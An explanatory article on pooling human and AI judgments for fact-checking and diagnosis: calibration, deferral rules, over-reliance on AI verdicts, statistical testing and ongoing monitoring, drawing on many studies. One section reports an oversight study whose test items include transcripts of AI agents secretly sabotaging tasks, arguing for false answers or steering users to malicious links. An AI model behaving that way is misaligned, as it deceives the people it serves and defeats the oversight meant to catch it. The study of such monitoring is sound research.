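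Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 50% chance of disease, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will count it in favour of disease and, with the estimated weights, go up to 59%. But if the AI's estimate already accounts correctly for the shadow and everything else relevant in the image, and the radiologist knows nothing beyond the image, the right answer is 30%. In the experiment, too, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own on average, while correct use of the AI would have lowered it.

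Agarwal and colleagues asked who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. Their best policy gives most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. Even where AI help most clearly improved radiologists' readings, the AI alone did better. Readings also took about 4% longer with AI help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. CheXpert dates from 2019, so the share of cases assigned to each reader would differ with a current system, but the radiologists' error in combining the evidence doesn't depend on the system's age.

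Moehring suggested two remedies to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy: training people to combine probabilities, and training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using. Amin and colleagues also recommend the second. A system trained that way might be a better adviser even if it is less accurate on its own.

### Too little trust and too much

People underweight AI advice in some studies, but in others they make obvious errors by following it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers were right on 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct and on 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In an earlier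 experiment described in the same paper, inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a person.

The same reviewer can trust the model too much on some claims and too little on others. Suppose the reviewer and the model disagree on 100 claims, and the model is right on 60 of them. A reviewer who follows the model on 60 claims relies on it as often as they should. But if they choose those 60 at random, they get only 52 claims right, 36 by following the model and 16 by overruling it. They wrongly follow the model on 24 claims and wrongly overrule it on another 24.

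*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by relying on the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell when it is right and when it is wrong. In the data it reanalysed from an earlier experiment, the second loss was much larger, and showing people explanations of the AI's answers brought no significant improvement. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore have done little, because they needed help seeing when it was wrong.

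### When the number itself adds little

A second experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), which updates a 2025 working paper, tested the choice between advice and deferral in fact-checking. Members of the public judged statements drawn from Wikipedia and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw this probability. The researchers used the results to predict how well other arrangements would work, then tested five arrangements on new participants.

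| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% |

The second stage's results were within 1.6 points of the predictions, and the last two arrangements did not differ significantly. If people must decide every case, for instance because a law requires it, showing them the AI's probability is worthwhile. Showing only three levels, like a traffic light, does almost as well, with a predicted accuracy of 73.2%.

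Once the AI decides the confident cases itself, reviewers learn almost nothing from its probabilities on the rest. The best rule deferred statements with a probability between 33% and 69%, so every probability a reviewer saw was close to "don't know". Reviewers could still add something, since they were right 62% of the time when the AI gave 50%.

People again underused confident advice, this time because they were overconfident in their own evidence rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found people underweighting an AI that gave verbal recommendations instead of probabilities. Praising the AI's accuracy won't correct reviewers' overconfidence in themselves, so their stated confidence needs the correction described earlier.

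Advice also affects effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found that this made participants' own evidence only slightly less precise. But in a system that pools judgments, a reviewer who stops searching because the model seems sure can no longer catch its confident mistakes.

They also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. That estimate concerns lay reviewers and simple encyclopedia facts, where a current model already has most of the relevant knowledge.

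### Evidence without a verdict

A screen can show more than a number. The study by Jain and colleagues compares the alternatives in the most detail, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the study treated the majority label as the truth. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with their majority verdict.

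The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Individual human raters, recruited online and not trained as fact-checkers, were right on 75.1%, and their majority answer was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the majority answer for those sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

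Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. Other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found hard. Ten separate groups of raters each saw a different display. One group saw no AI output, while the others saw various combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations ("evidence"), reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One group saw two complete AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. Every display with AI output warned that it could be misleading.

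The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the displays. For the full output, the accuracy when the AI was wrong is calculated from the other two figures in that row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
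| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Of the displays, only search results with evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The full output helped more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it led many raters to answer wrongly where they would otherwise have been right, an effect called *over-reliance*. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without its reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong too, but the drop was not statistically significant.

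Quotations leave the rater to draw the conclusion. If a model finds the right page but misreads it, a rater who sees only the page can still read it correctly. A rater who also sees a confident explanation can accept the model's answer instead. This may be why evidence still seemed slightly useful on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong.

Over-reliance is especially damaging after deferral. In the table, showing the full output adds about 15 points when the AI is right and takes away about 16 when it is wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the display would do net harm whenever the AI was right on less than about 53% of the cases shown. The AI's accuracy is far above that level across all 1,918 sentences, but close to it on the sentences a deferral rule selects. A display that does well in a test on all claims may therefore fail on the claims deferred to reviewers.

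Search results alone (68.7%) and the debate (64.9%) avoided over-reliance, but they did not help raters even when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored them. The debate was twice as long as any other display, and the AI had no training in arguing for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate in general. Accurate verdicts can also fail to help. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

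Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but raters who saw the AI's full output relied on it too much with or without the bonus. Unaided raters did better when offered the bonus, judging 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong correctly, compared with 61.4% without it.

### The 91.3% result and what practice changed

A single rater per sentence doesn't give a majority answer, so the team repeated the evidence display with 264 participants and more ratings per sentence. On the 280 sentences, individuals were now right 75.1% of the time, and the majority answer was right 84.5% of the time. With the AI deciding the other sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters.

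The evidence probably doesn't account for all of this two-point gain. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the evidence wave was open to people who had taken part before, and they may have improved with practice. The earlier comparison between separate groups is cleaner, and there evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%.

A later wave showed how much practice can matter. Raters from the same pool, now more experienced, were right without help on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3%. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the full output with the AI's confidence reduced it to 70.0%.

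| What practised raters saw | Overall accuracy with deferral |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters had probably learned to find similar pages themselves, so the AI's search helped them less, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. These results show that a display can stop helping raters during a single project. They don't show that experienced reviewers never benefit from evidence, because the AI did not change between waves, and a newer one might find sources that even practised raters miss. Deferral still worked, because the practised raters remained far more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

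### An order for the screen

These results suggest showing the reviewer information in stages and recording a probability at each one:

1. The reviewer judges the claim alone, and the system stores that probability so that nobody can change it later.
2. The screen shows the pages and quotations the model found, without its verdict or confidence, and the reviewer gives a second probability.
3. The system pools the second probability with the model's, using weights fitted to earlier judgments from this same stage.
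4. If the reviewer has to see the verdict, it comes last, and the system records any change of mind separately.

Recording the reviewer's first probability preserves their independent opinion and may also reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer first. This does not fully solve the problem, though, because some of the misuse that Agarwal and colleagues measured in radiology came from people who had already recorded an unaided reading.

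In the second stage, the reviewer can notice that they and the model relied on the same source, which no formula can detect. Suppose, as before, that the model relied on an encyclopedia page copied from the reviewer's own newspaper archive. A reviewer who sees the page can recognize the source and keep their estimate at 63%. If the screen had shown only the model's 70%, it would have looked like independent evidence. But the model also determines what the reviewer reads. If it found only the website with the wrong dates, the reviewer may make a mistake they would have avoided alone. Comparing the reviewer's first and second probabilities on labelled claims shows how often this happens.

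Hiding the AI's verdict means people benefit less from it when it is correct. When the AI was right, raters who saw only the evidence reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 86% for those who saw its verdicts. Pooling can recover some of this loss because the formula still includes the model's probability. The formula counts it once, with a known weight, instead of leaving its influence to how much each reviewer happens to shift. If the reviewer must make the final decision, pooling can't make up the loss, and the developer has to test whether showing the verdict helps more than it hurts on the claims in question.

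All the AI displays also made raters slower. Their speed fell from about 25 sentences an hour in the first, unaided wave to about 15 in the wave with evidence, partly because those sentences were harder. If a developer defers 146 of every 1,000 claims, the same share as Jain and colleagues, and one reviewer judges each, the work takes about ten hours at the slower speed instead of six. At $30 an hour, the extra time costs about $120. A gain of six points on 146 claims is about nine more correct verdicts, worth $350 if each mistake costs $40. The evidence is therefore worth the expense for new reviewers, but not for practised ones who gain nothing from it. Asking for an unaided judgment before showing the evidence adds more time, so a developer with few reviewer hours might do so for only a random fifth of the deferred claims.

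Fitting the weights also requires labelled claims. As calculated earlier, 400 jointly labelled claims still leave each judge's weight uncertain by about 0.23, and every new display needs its own set. Few developers can label enough claims for ten displays. A more realistic plan is to pick one or two, keep them fixed, and have reviewers judge a small random share of claims unaided as a comparison. If reviewers stop doing better with a display than without it, the developer should remove it and return to the weights for separate judgments, refitting them if the reviewers have improved.

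## Testing whether the combination beats its members

A combined system depends on many estimates, including the calibration curves, the correlation, the pooling weights and the deferral threshold. Small errors in each can add up and make the system perform worse than the model alone. The developer therefore needs to test the finished system on labelled claims not used to build it.

### What to compare it with

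Suppose, as before, that the model is right on 82% of claims and the reviewer on 75%. The combination has to beat 82%, or more if the model can do better without the reviewer. If the majority verdict of twenty runs is right on 84%, the combination has to beat 84%, because extra runs are much cheaper than a reviewer. Combining several different models may be more accurate still. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), merged lists from three language models contained the right diagnosis in 75.3% of cases, compared with 59.0% for the average single model.

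The developer should also test several humans without any AI, because otherwise the AI could get credit for a gain that any second opinion would have brought. If three reviewers are each right on 75% of claims and err independently, their majority verdict is right on 84%. Real reviewers share errors, so they gain less. Majority voting raised accuracy from 75% to 81% among the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

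Groups must be the same size for such comparisons to be fair. Shi and colleagues discovered that older ratings had been mixed into their unassisted group. As a result, on one dataset about seven people voted on each question in that group and only three in the assisted groups, and the unassisted group looked stronger simply because it had more voters. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from one assisted group, whose form restricted what people could type, and this difference caused most of that group's apparent advantage.

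The last comparison is with an *oracle*, a rule that gives the right answer whenever either judge does. On the 400 claims in the earlier table, the oracle would get 36 more right than the model, a gain of nine percentage points. Shi and colleagues show that the oracle's gain over the better judge always equals the share of claims that only the weaker judge gets right.

On true-or-false claims, the oracle's score partly reflects luck. Two people who answer by flipping coins would disagree on half the claims. One of them must be right whenever they disagree, so an oracle choosing between them would score 75%.

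### Separate claims and paired comparisons

As with a calibration curve, the developer should fit the weights and thresholds on one part of the labelled claims and score the system once on the rest. Sentences from the same AI answer belong in the same part, since they may share a source or a mistake.

Choosing the judge to beat needs the same care, because picking the one with the higher test score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose two judges are each right on 75% of claims in the long run, and the test has 100 claims. The higher of their two scores will average about 77%. A combination that is right on 76% in the long run would then look like a failure. Picking the better judge on the fitting claims avoids this.

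Both systems should answer the same test claims. *McNemar's test* then compares them using only the claims that exactly one of them got right. If the combination is right on 30 of these and wrong on 20, the result would be weak evidence of a gain, because a fair coin tossed 50 times would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

### Nine sources and one small model

Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered expert science, logic puzzles, long stories and facts that people can look up. Three of the sources were transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, and raters had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does routine tasks such as booking travel and may secretly sabotage them. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for false answers, and in Hidden Agenda, a tutor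 may be steering the user towards a suspicious link.

The AI's answer was the most common one among 20 responses from GPT-5-mini. The human answer was the majority answer from up to three people, drawn from 420 online participants who could search the web and use AI tools but were told not to rely on AI alone. GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of the questions from one source, which left little to improve, so the team dropped that source. Of the remaining 1,586 questions, they used 634 for fitting and 952 for testing.

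| Test questions | Humans right | Humans wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 | 266 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 211 |

The AI was right on 656 questions (68.9%) and the humans on 475 (49.9%). An oracle that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have got 741 right (77.8%), because the humans were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

The team tried three deferral rules. The first passed a question to the humans when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. The second also required the humans' confidence to be above a threshold of its own, and the third required the humans to be more confident than the AI. The best result was 69.3%, or 660 right answers, compared with 656 for the AI alone. That rule deferred on only 9 of the 85 questions that the humans got right and the AI got wrong. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced five of the AI's right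 answers with wrong ones.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where the humans could help. It averaged 77% on questions that only the AI got right, 65% on those that only the humans got right, and 52% on those that neither did. Deferring to the humans when confidence is low therefore mostly sends them questions that are hard for them too. Even a confidence threshold tuned on the test questions would have raised accuracy to only 69.5%.

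The deception transcripts made up 19% of the test questions but 33% of those that only the humans got right. People tended to notice social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and departures from instructions. But on the deception transcripts, every measure of AI confidence the team tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. A deferral rule based on the type of threat might do better.

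The SHADE-Arena results should be read with some caution because 71 of the 106 transcripts were deceptive. Calling every transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time, while the AI was right 59% of the time. The test should therefore also compare the combination with a constant answer.

### Two kinds of help on the hardest questions

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance could make people more useful on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The AI got 37.7% of the 122 test questions in this group right.

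In *top-two assistance*, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, their 5.3-point improvement was not statistically significant, and they adopted its wrong suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. With this help, the full system again reached 69.3%.

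In *subtask delegation*, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked people for the rest. It then combined these answers into a final answer. The full system reached 69.2%, but the effect varied greatly by task. The counts below are for majority answers before any deferral rule was applied.

| Questions | Right without help | Right with subtasks |
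|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (20) | 9 | 11 |
| Long stories (16) | 6 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions (11) | 0 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science (12) | 6 | 1 |
| Deception transcripts (17) | 9 | 0 |

Splitting a question helped when its parts could be looked up separately. It failed completely on deception because the AI divided the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. For example, the AI split one transcript, in which a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, into ten subtasks about gardening, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

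### What a gain of four questions can show

The rule was right and the AI alone wrong on nine questions, and the reverse was true on five. A fair coin would split 14 tosses at least that unevenly 42% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.4 to +1.2 points, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a useful gain.

Xu and colleagues report a *power* of 5.4%, meaning that a study the size of theirs had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points if the gain was real. That is barely higher than the 5% chance, at the usual significance level, of finding an effect when none exists. Xu's team had planned for a gain like the 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues found, and had calculated that 1,500 questions would be enough to detect it.

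The 5.4% matches a calculation that treats the AI and the combination as if they had answered separate sets of questions. On that basis, an 80% chance of detecting the gain would take about 190,000 questions for each. A paired comparison needs far fewer. If d is the share of questions that exactly one system gets right and g is the gain, the number needed for 80% power is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / g².

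Here d is 14/952 and g is 4/952, so n is about 6,500. By the same reasoning, the original study had a power of about 19%. These figures rest on only 14 questions. If the true gain were half as large with the same d, n would be about 26,000.

Most of those 6,500 questions would not need labels if they were true-or-false claims. When the combination and the model give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so only the claims where they differ, which would be about 100, affect the comparison. The rules that Xu and colleagues tested deferred at most about 7% of questions, so a single reviewer would have to judge no more than about 460 claims, which would take about 18 hours at 25 an hour.

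Even a real gain of this size may cost more than it saves. At $40 per mistake, four fewer mistakes in a thousand claims save about $160. If the rule sends 70 of the thousand to three raters each, at $1.20 per judgment, the ratings cost about $250.

### Stronger models

The study doesn't show what experts could add, since its lay raters had little chance of correctly answering questions that need specialist knowledge. It also tested only one fairly small model, and some of the public questions may have been in that model's training data. A stronger model would usually make fewer mistakes for people to correct, but it might also signal more reliably when it is wrong.

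Shi and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the earlier study, repeated the test with Claude Sonnet and Gemini on 3,957 questions. They chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the AI had no large lead. Sonnet scored 65.3%, about three points above the human majority, and an oracle would have reached 78.0%. These conditions were far more favourable to a combination than those in the earlier study.

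Deferral still didn't help on average. The team tried 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the confidence signal, its correction and the pair of judges. For each, they reported the deferral rule that did best on the test questions, which should have biased the results in deferral's favor. Even so, deferral averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge, with some configurations gaining and others losing.

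Confidence signals were again weak. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. As expected, recalibration changed these scores little. The team also trained classifiers on the internal activations of a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. These helped on some datasets, but none consistently beat the better judge.

### Groups that did better

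In medical diagnosis, mixed groups of physicians and language models have done much better. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, with 40,762 diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

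A program matched all the answers to standard medical terms. It gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on. It then multiplied the points by a weight for the physician or model that gave the answer. All physicians shared one weight, and each model had its own. The team fitted the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

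Mixed groups of physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The five models together were more accurate than 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician still improved their combined accuracy. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also helped, so the AI added more than another human would have.

The model that missed the fewest diagnoses left the right one off its list in 34% of cases, and a physician listed it in 30% of those. The physicians could therefore correct the model in about 10% of all cases, which is not unusually high and is close to the 8.9% that Xu and colleagues found. Here, however, the scoring could find many of these diagnoses without a deferral rule, because with tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers are less likely to match than right ones. If two physicians and a model each put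 a different disease first but all put the same one second, that disease gets 1.5 points and ranks first (with equal weights). On a true-or-false claim, by contrast, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

Each case's author supplied the reference diagnosis, and the platform's editors vetted it before any user attempted the case, which is good practice. But the editors may have favoured cases with educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they report as an upper bound for clinical practice. The models are also more than two years old.

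Yáñez and colleagues found gains even with only two possible answers, in the earlier test of telling a real neuroscience abstract from an altered one. Each team member gave a confidence score, positive for one version and negative for the other, and a logistic regression set each member's weight. They tested each of the 100 abstracts with weights fitted to the other 99. Adding a human helped all seven possible teams of one, two or three Llama 2 models.

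They report a p-value below 0.0001, but they calculated it as if the seven teams were separate evidence, when all seven comparisons used the same 503 judgments from 171 neuroscientists. They also deliberately chose abstracts on which the models' lead was small, and left out the best-performing models. Their study shows that confidence-weighted pooling can work in favourable conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

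A simpler method, which needs no fitted weights, has a human and an AI judge each case separately and calls in a second human only when they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Beyond AI advice* with over 41,000 existing judgments from ten datasets, mostly on medical images, misinformation and online reviews. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, but it needed the second human in 22% to 49% of cases. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second human sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

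Beating advice is easier than beating the AI. If the reviewers and the model in the running example erred independently, this method would be right on 87% of claims, compared with 82% for the model. But in the table of 400 claims, they share errors and disagree on 100. In the data from Berger and colleagues, the second human was right in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and 47% of those where the AI was wrong. At those rates, the method would get 326 claims right, two fewer than the model alone.

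### What the meta-analyses find

The largest syntheses are by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. In 2024 they combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older AI systems. On average, human–AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell 0.23 short of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination of human and AI beat the human by 0.46 when the human was the better judge, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combinations showed losses on decisions and gains on creating content, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

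*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then introduced an updating version that covers only generative AI. AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 this version included 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was the same. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of human and AI by 0.35. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments may explain this.

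Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the comparison with the better judge, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Some of the shortfall may also come from choosing the "better" judge after each experiment, based on which one happened to score higher. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### Why the results disagree

The accuracy gap explains part of the pattern. When the AI is much better, most of a person's disagreements with it are mistakes, so a system has to be very selective about following the person. GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the raters, and for every question that only the raters got right, there were three that only GPT-5-mini got right. But a small gap does not guarantee a gain. Shi and colleagues found no average gain with a gap of three points, while Zöller and colleagues found a gain even though the best model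 listed the right diagnosis in 66% of cases and the average physician in 51%.

When humans and models make the same errors, any rule for combining them has less to gain. Models and experts shared few errors in the neuroscience task, where they found different abstracts hard. In Shi and colleagues' study, humans and models shared more errors, but an oracle could still have gained over 12 points, so shared error can't explain why the study's deferral rules gained nothing.

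The quality of the confidence signal probably explains why the results differed between AI oversight and diagnosis. Neither study of AI oversight found a reliable signal of when the person is right and the model is wrong. In diagnosis, agreement among sources provided such a signal, because two people seldom name the same wrong disease by chance.

Berger and colleagues note that most research on human–AI collaboration has people decide after seeing the AI's suggestion. The meta-analyses' results therefore also reflect errors from trusting the suggestion too much or too little. A formula that combines independent judgments with well-chosen weights avoids these errors, so the meta-analyses are weak evidence against pooling such judgments.

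### When only some outcomes come to light

A system that passes its test can still get worse later, and the developer will usually learn the truth about only some claims. Readers may complain about a false claim that stayed in an answer, but few will notice that the system struck a true one. If the developer adjusts the threshold in response to complaints, the system will strike more and more true claims.

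The cases people check are also unusual. Suppose the system handles 5,000 claims a month and defers 730, and the developer learns the truth about all 730. The system was right on 540 of them. The developer also labels a random 85 of the other 4,270 claims, and the system was right on 79. Counting all the labelled claims equally gives an accuracy of 76%. But each of the 85 represents about 50 claims, and giving them that weight raises the estimate to 90%.

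The labels may be biased towards one judge, especially if the reviewer's colleagues produce them. Suppose that in the table of 400 claims, the labels repeat half of the reviewer's 100 mistakes, including half of those the model shares. The reviewer then appears right on 87.5% of claims and the model on 78.5%, although the true figures are 75% and 82%. The developer would defer more claims to the reviewer, who is actually the weaker judge. Whoever sets the labels should work from primary sources, with more time than the reviewer had, and without seeing either judge's verdict.

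### When the judges change

A model update can change confidence without changing accuracy. If the new version gives 90% confidence where the old one gave 65%, a system with a 70% threshold will stop sending those claims to the reviewer, even if the model is wrong just as often. Before switching, the developer should run the new version on a few hundred stored claims that already have labels and unaided human judgments. This takes no reviewer time and provides enough data to refit the calibration curve, the correlation and the threshold. The stored set must also include recent claims, because the new model may have been trained on the answers to old ones.

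Reviewers' skill can also change. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, while Berger and colleagues worry that people who always see AI advice will lose the ability to judge without it. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help only during training then found 74.7% of the positive cases unaided, compared with 70.6% for people who had help only during the task.

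Feedback may help reviewers keep their skill. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 meta-analysis and found better results in experiments where people learned the correct outcome or saw explanations of the AI's answers. Once a test claim has a label, a developer can tell reviewers the correct answer and then stop using that claim to test them.

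### Signs to watch

Some warning signs need no labels, so the developer can check them every week.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The share of deferred claims changes suddenly | A model update or a new kind of claim |
| Reviewer and model agree more often when judging separately | Reviewers are consulting a similar AI system |
| Reviewers spend much less time on each claim | Practice, or less careful checking |
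| Complaints concern claims the model was sure about | Confident errors that the deferral rule never passes on |

If reviewers record a judgment before and after seeing the AI's output, the developer can also use the labels to check whether showing the output helps. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses a *correction rate*, the share of wrong first diagnoses that the AI's help put right, and a *misleading rate*, the share of right first diagnoses that it turned wrong. It subtracts the misleading rate from the correction rate to get a net benefit, but the two rates apply to different numbers of cases. If a reviewer starts out right on 75 claims in 100, a correction rate of 20% gains 5 claims and a misleading rate of 10% loses 7.5. The calculated net benefit is 10 points, but accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The developer should instead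 compare the number of claims gained with the number lost.

### A schedule of blind double judgments

To catch the remaining problems, the developer needs a regular random sample that both judges rate separately. With 5,000 claims a month, a workable schedule is:

- **Every month**, draw 100 claims at random from all 5,000, including those the model is sure about. Mix them into the reviewer's normal queue without any AI output, so that the reviewer can't tell which claims are part of the test. A third person then labels them. The reviewer's part takes about four hours.
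- **Every quarter**, use the latest 300 claims to check both calibration curves and the correlation, and refit them if they have clearly shifted.
- **Before every model update**, run the new version on the stored claims.
- **Throughout**, label every deferred claim on which the reviewer and the model disagree.

A hundred claims a month are enough to detect only large changes in accuracy. If the model's true accuracy is still 82%, it will get fewer than 75 right in about 3% of months, so a score that low is worth investigating. This threshold would detect a fall to 70% within a month about five times in six, but a fall to 79% only about one time in seven.

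After a year, the sample has 1,200 claims. If the combination and the model differ on 5% of them, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.8 percentage points. The labelled disagreements are more useful for detecting smaller gains because they come from all 60,000 claims. If the reviewer overturned as many right verdicts as wrong ones in those disagreements, the developer should stop deferring to the reviewer. The monthly sample should continue even then, since a later model or a more experienced reviewer could change the result.
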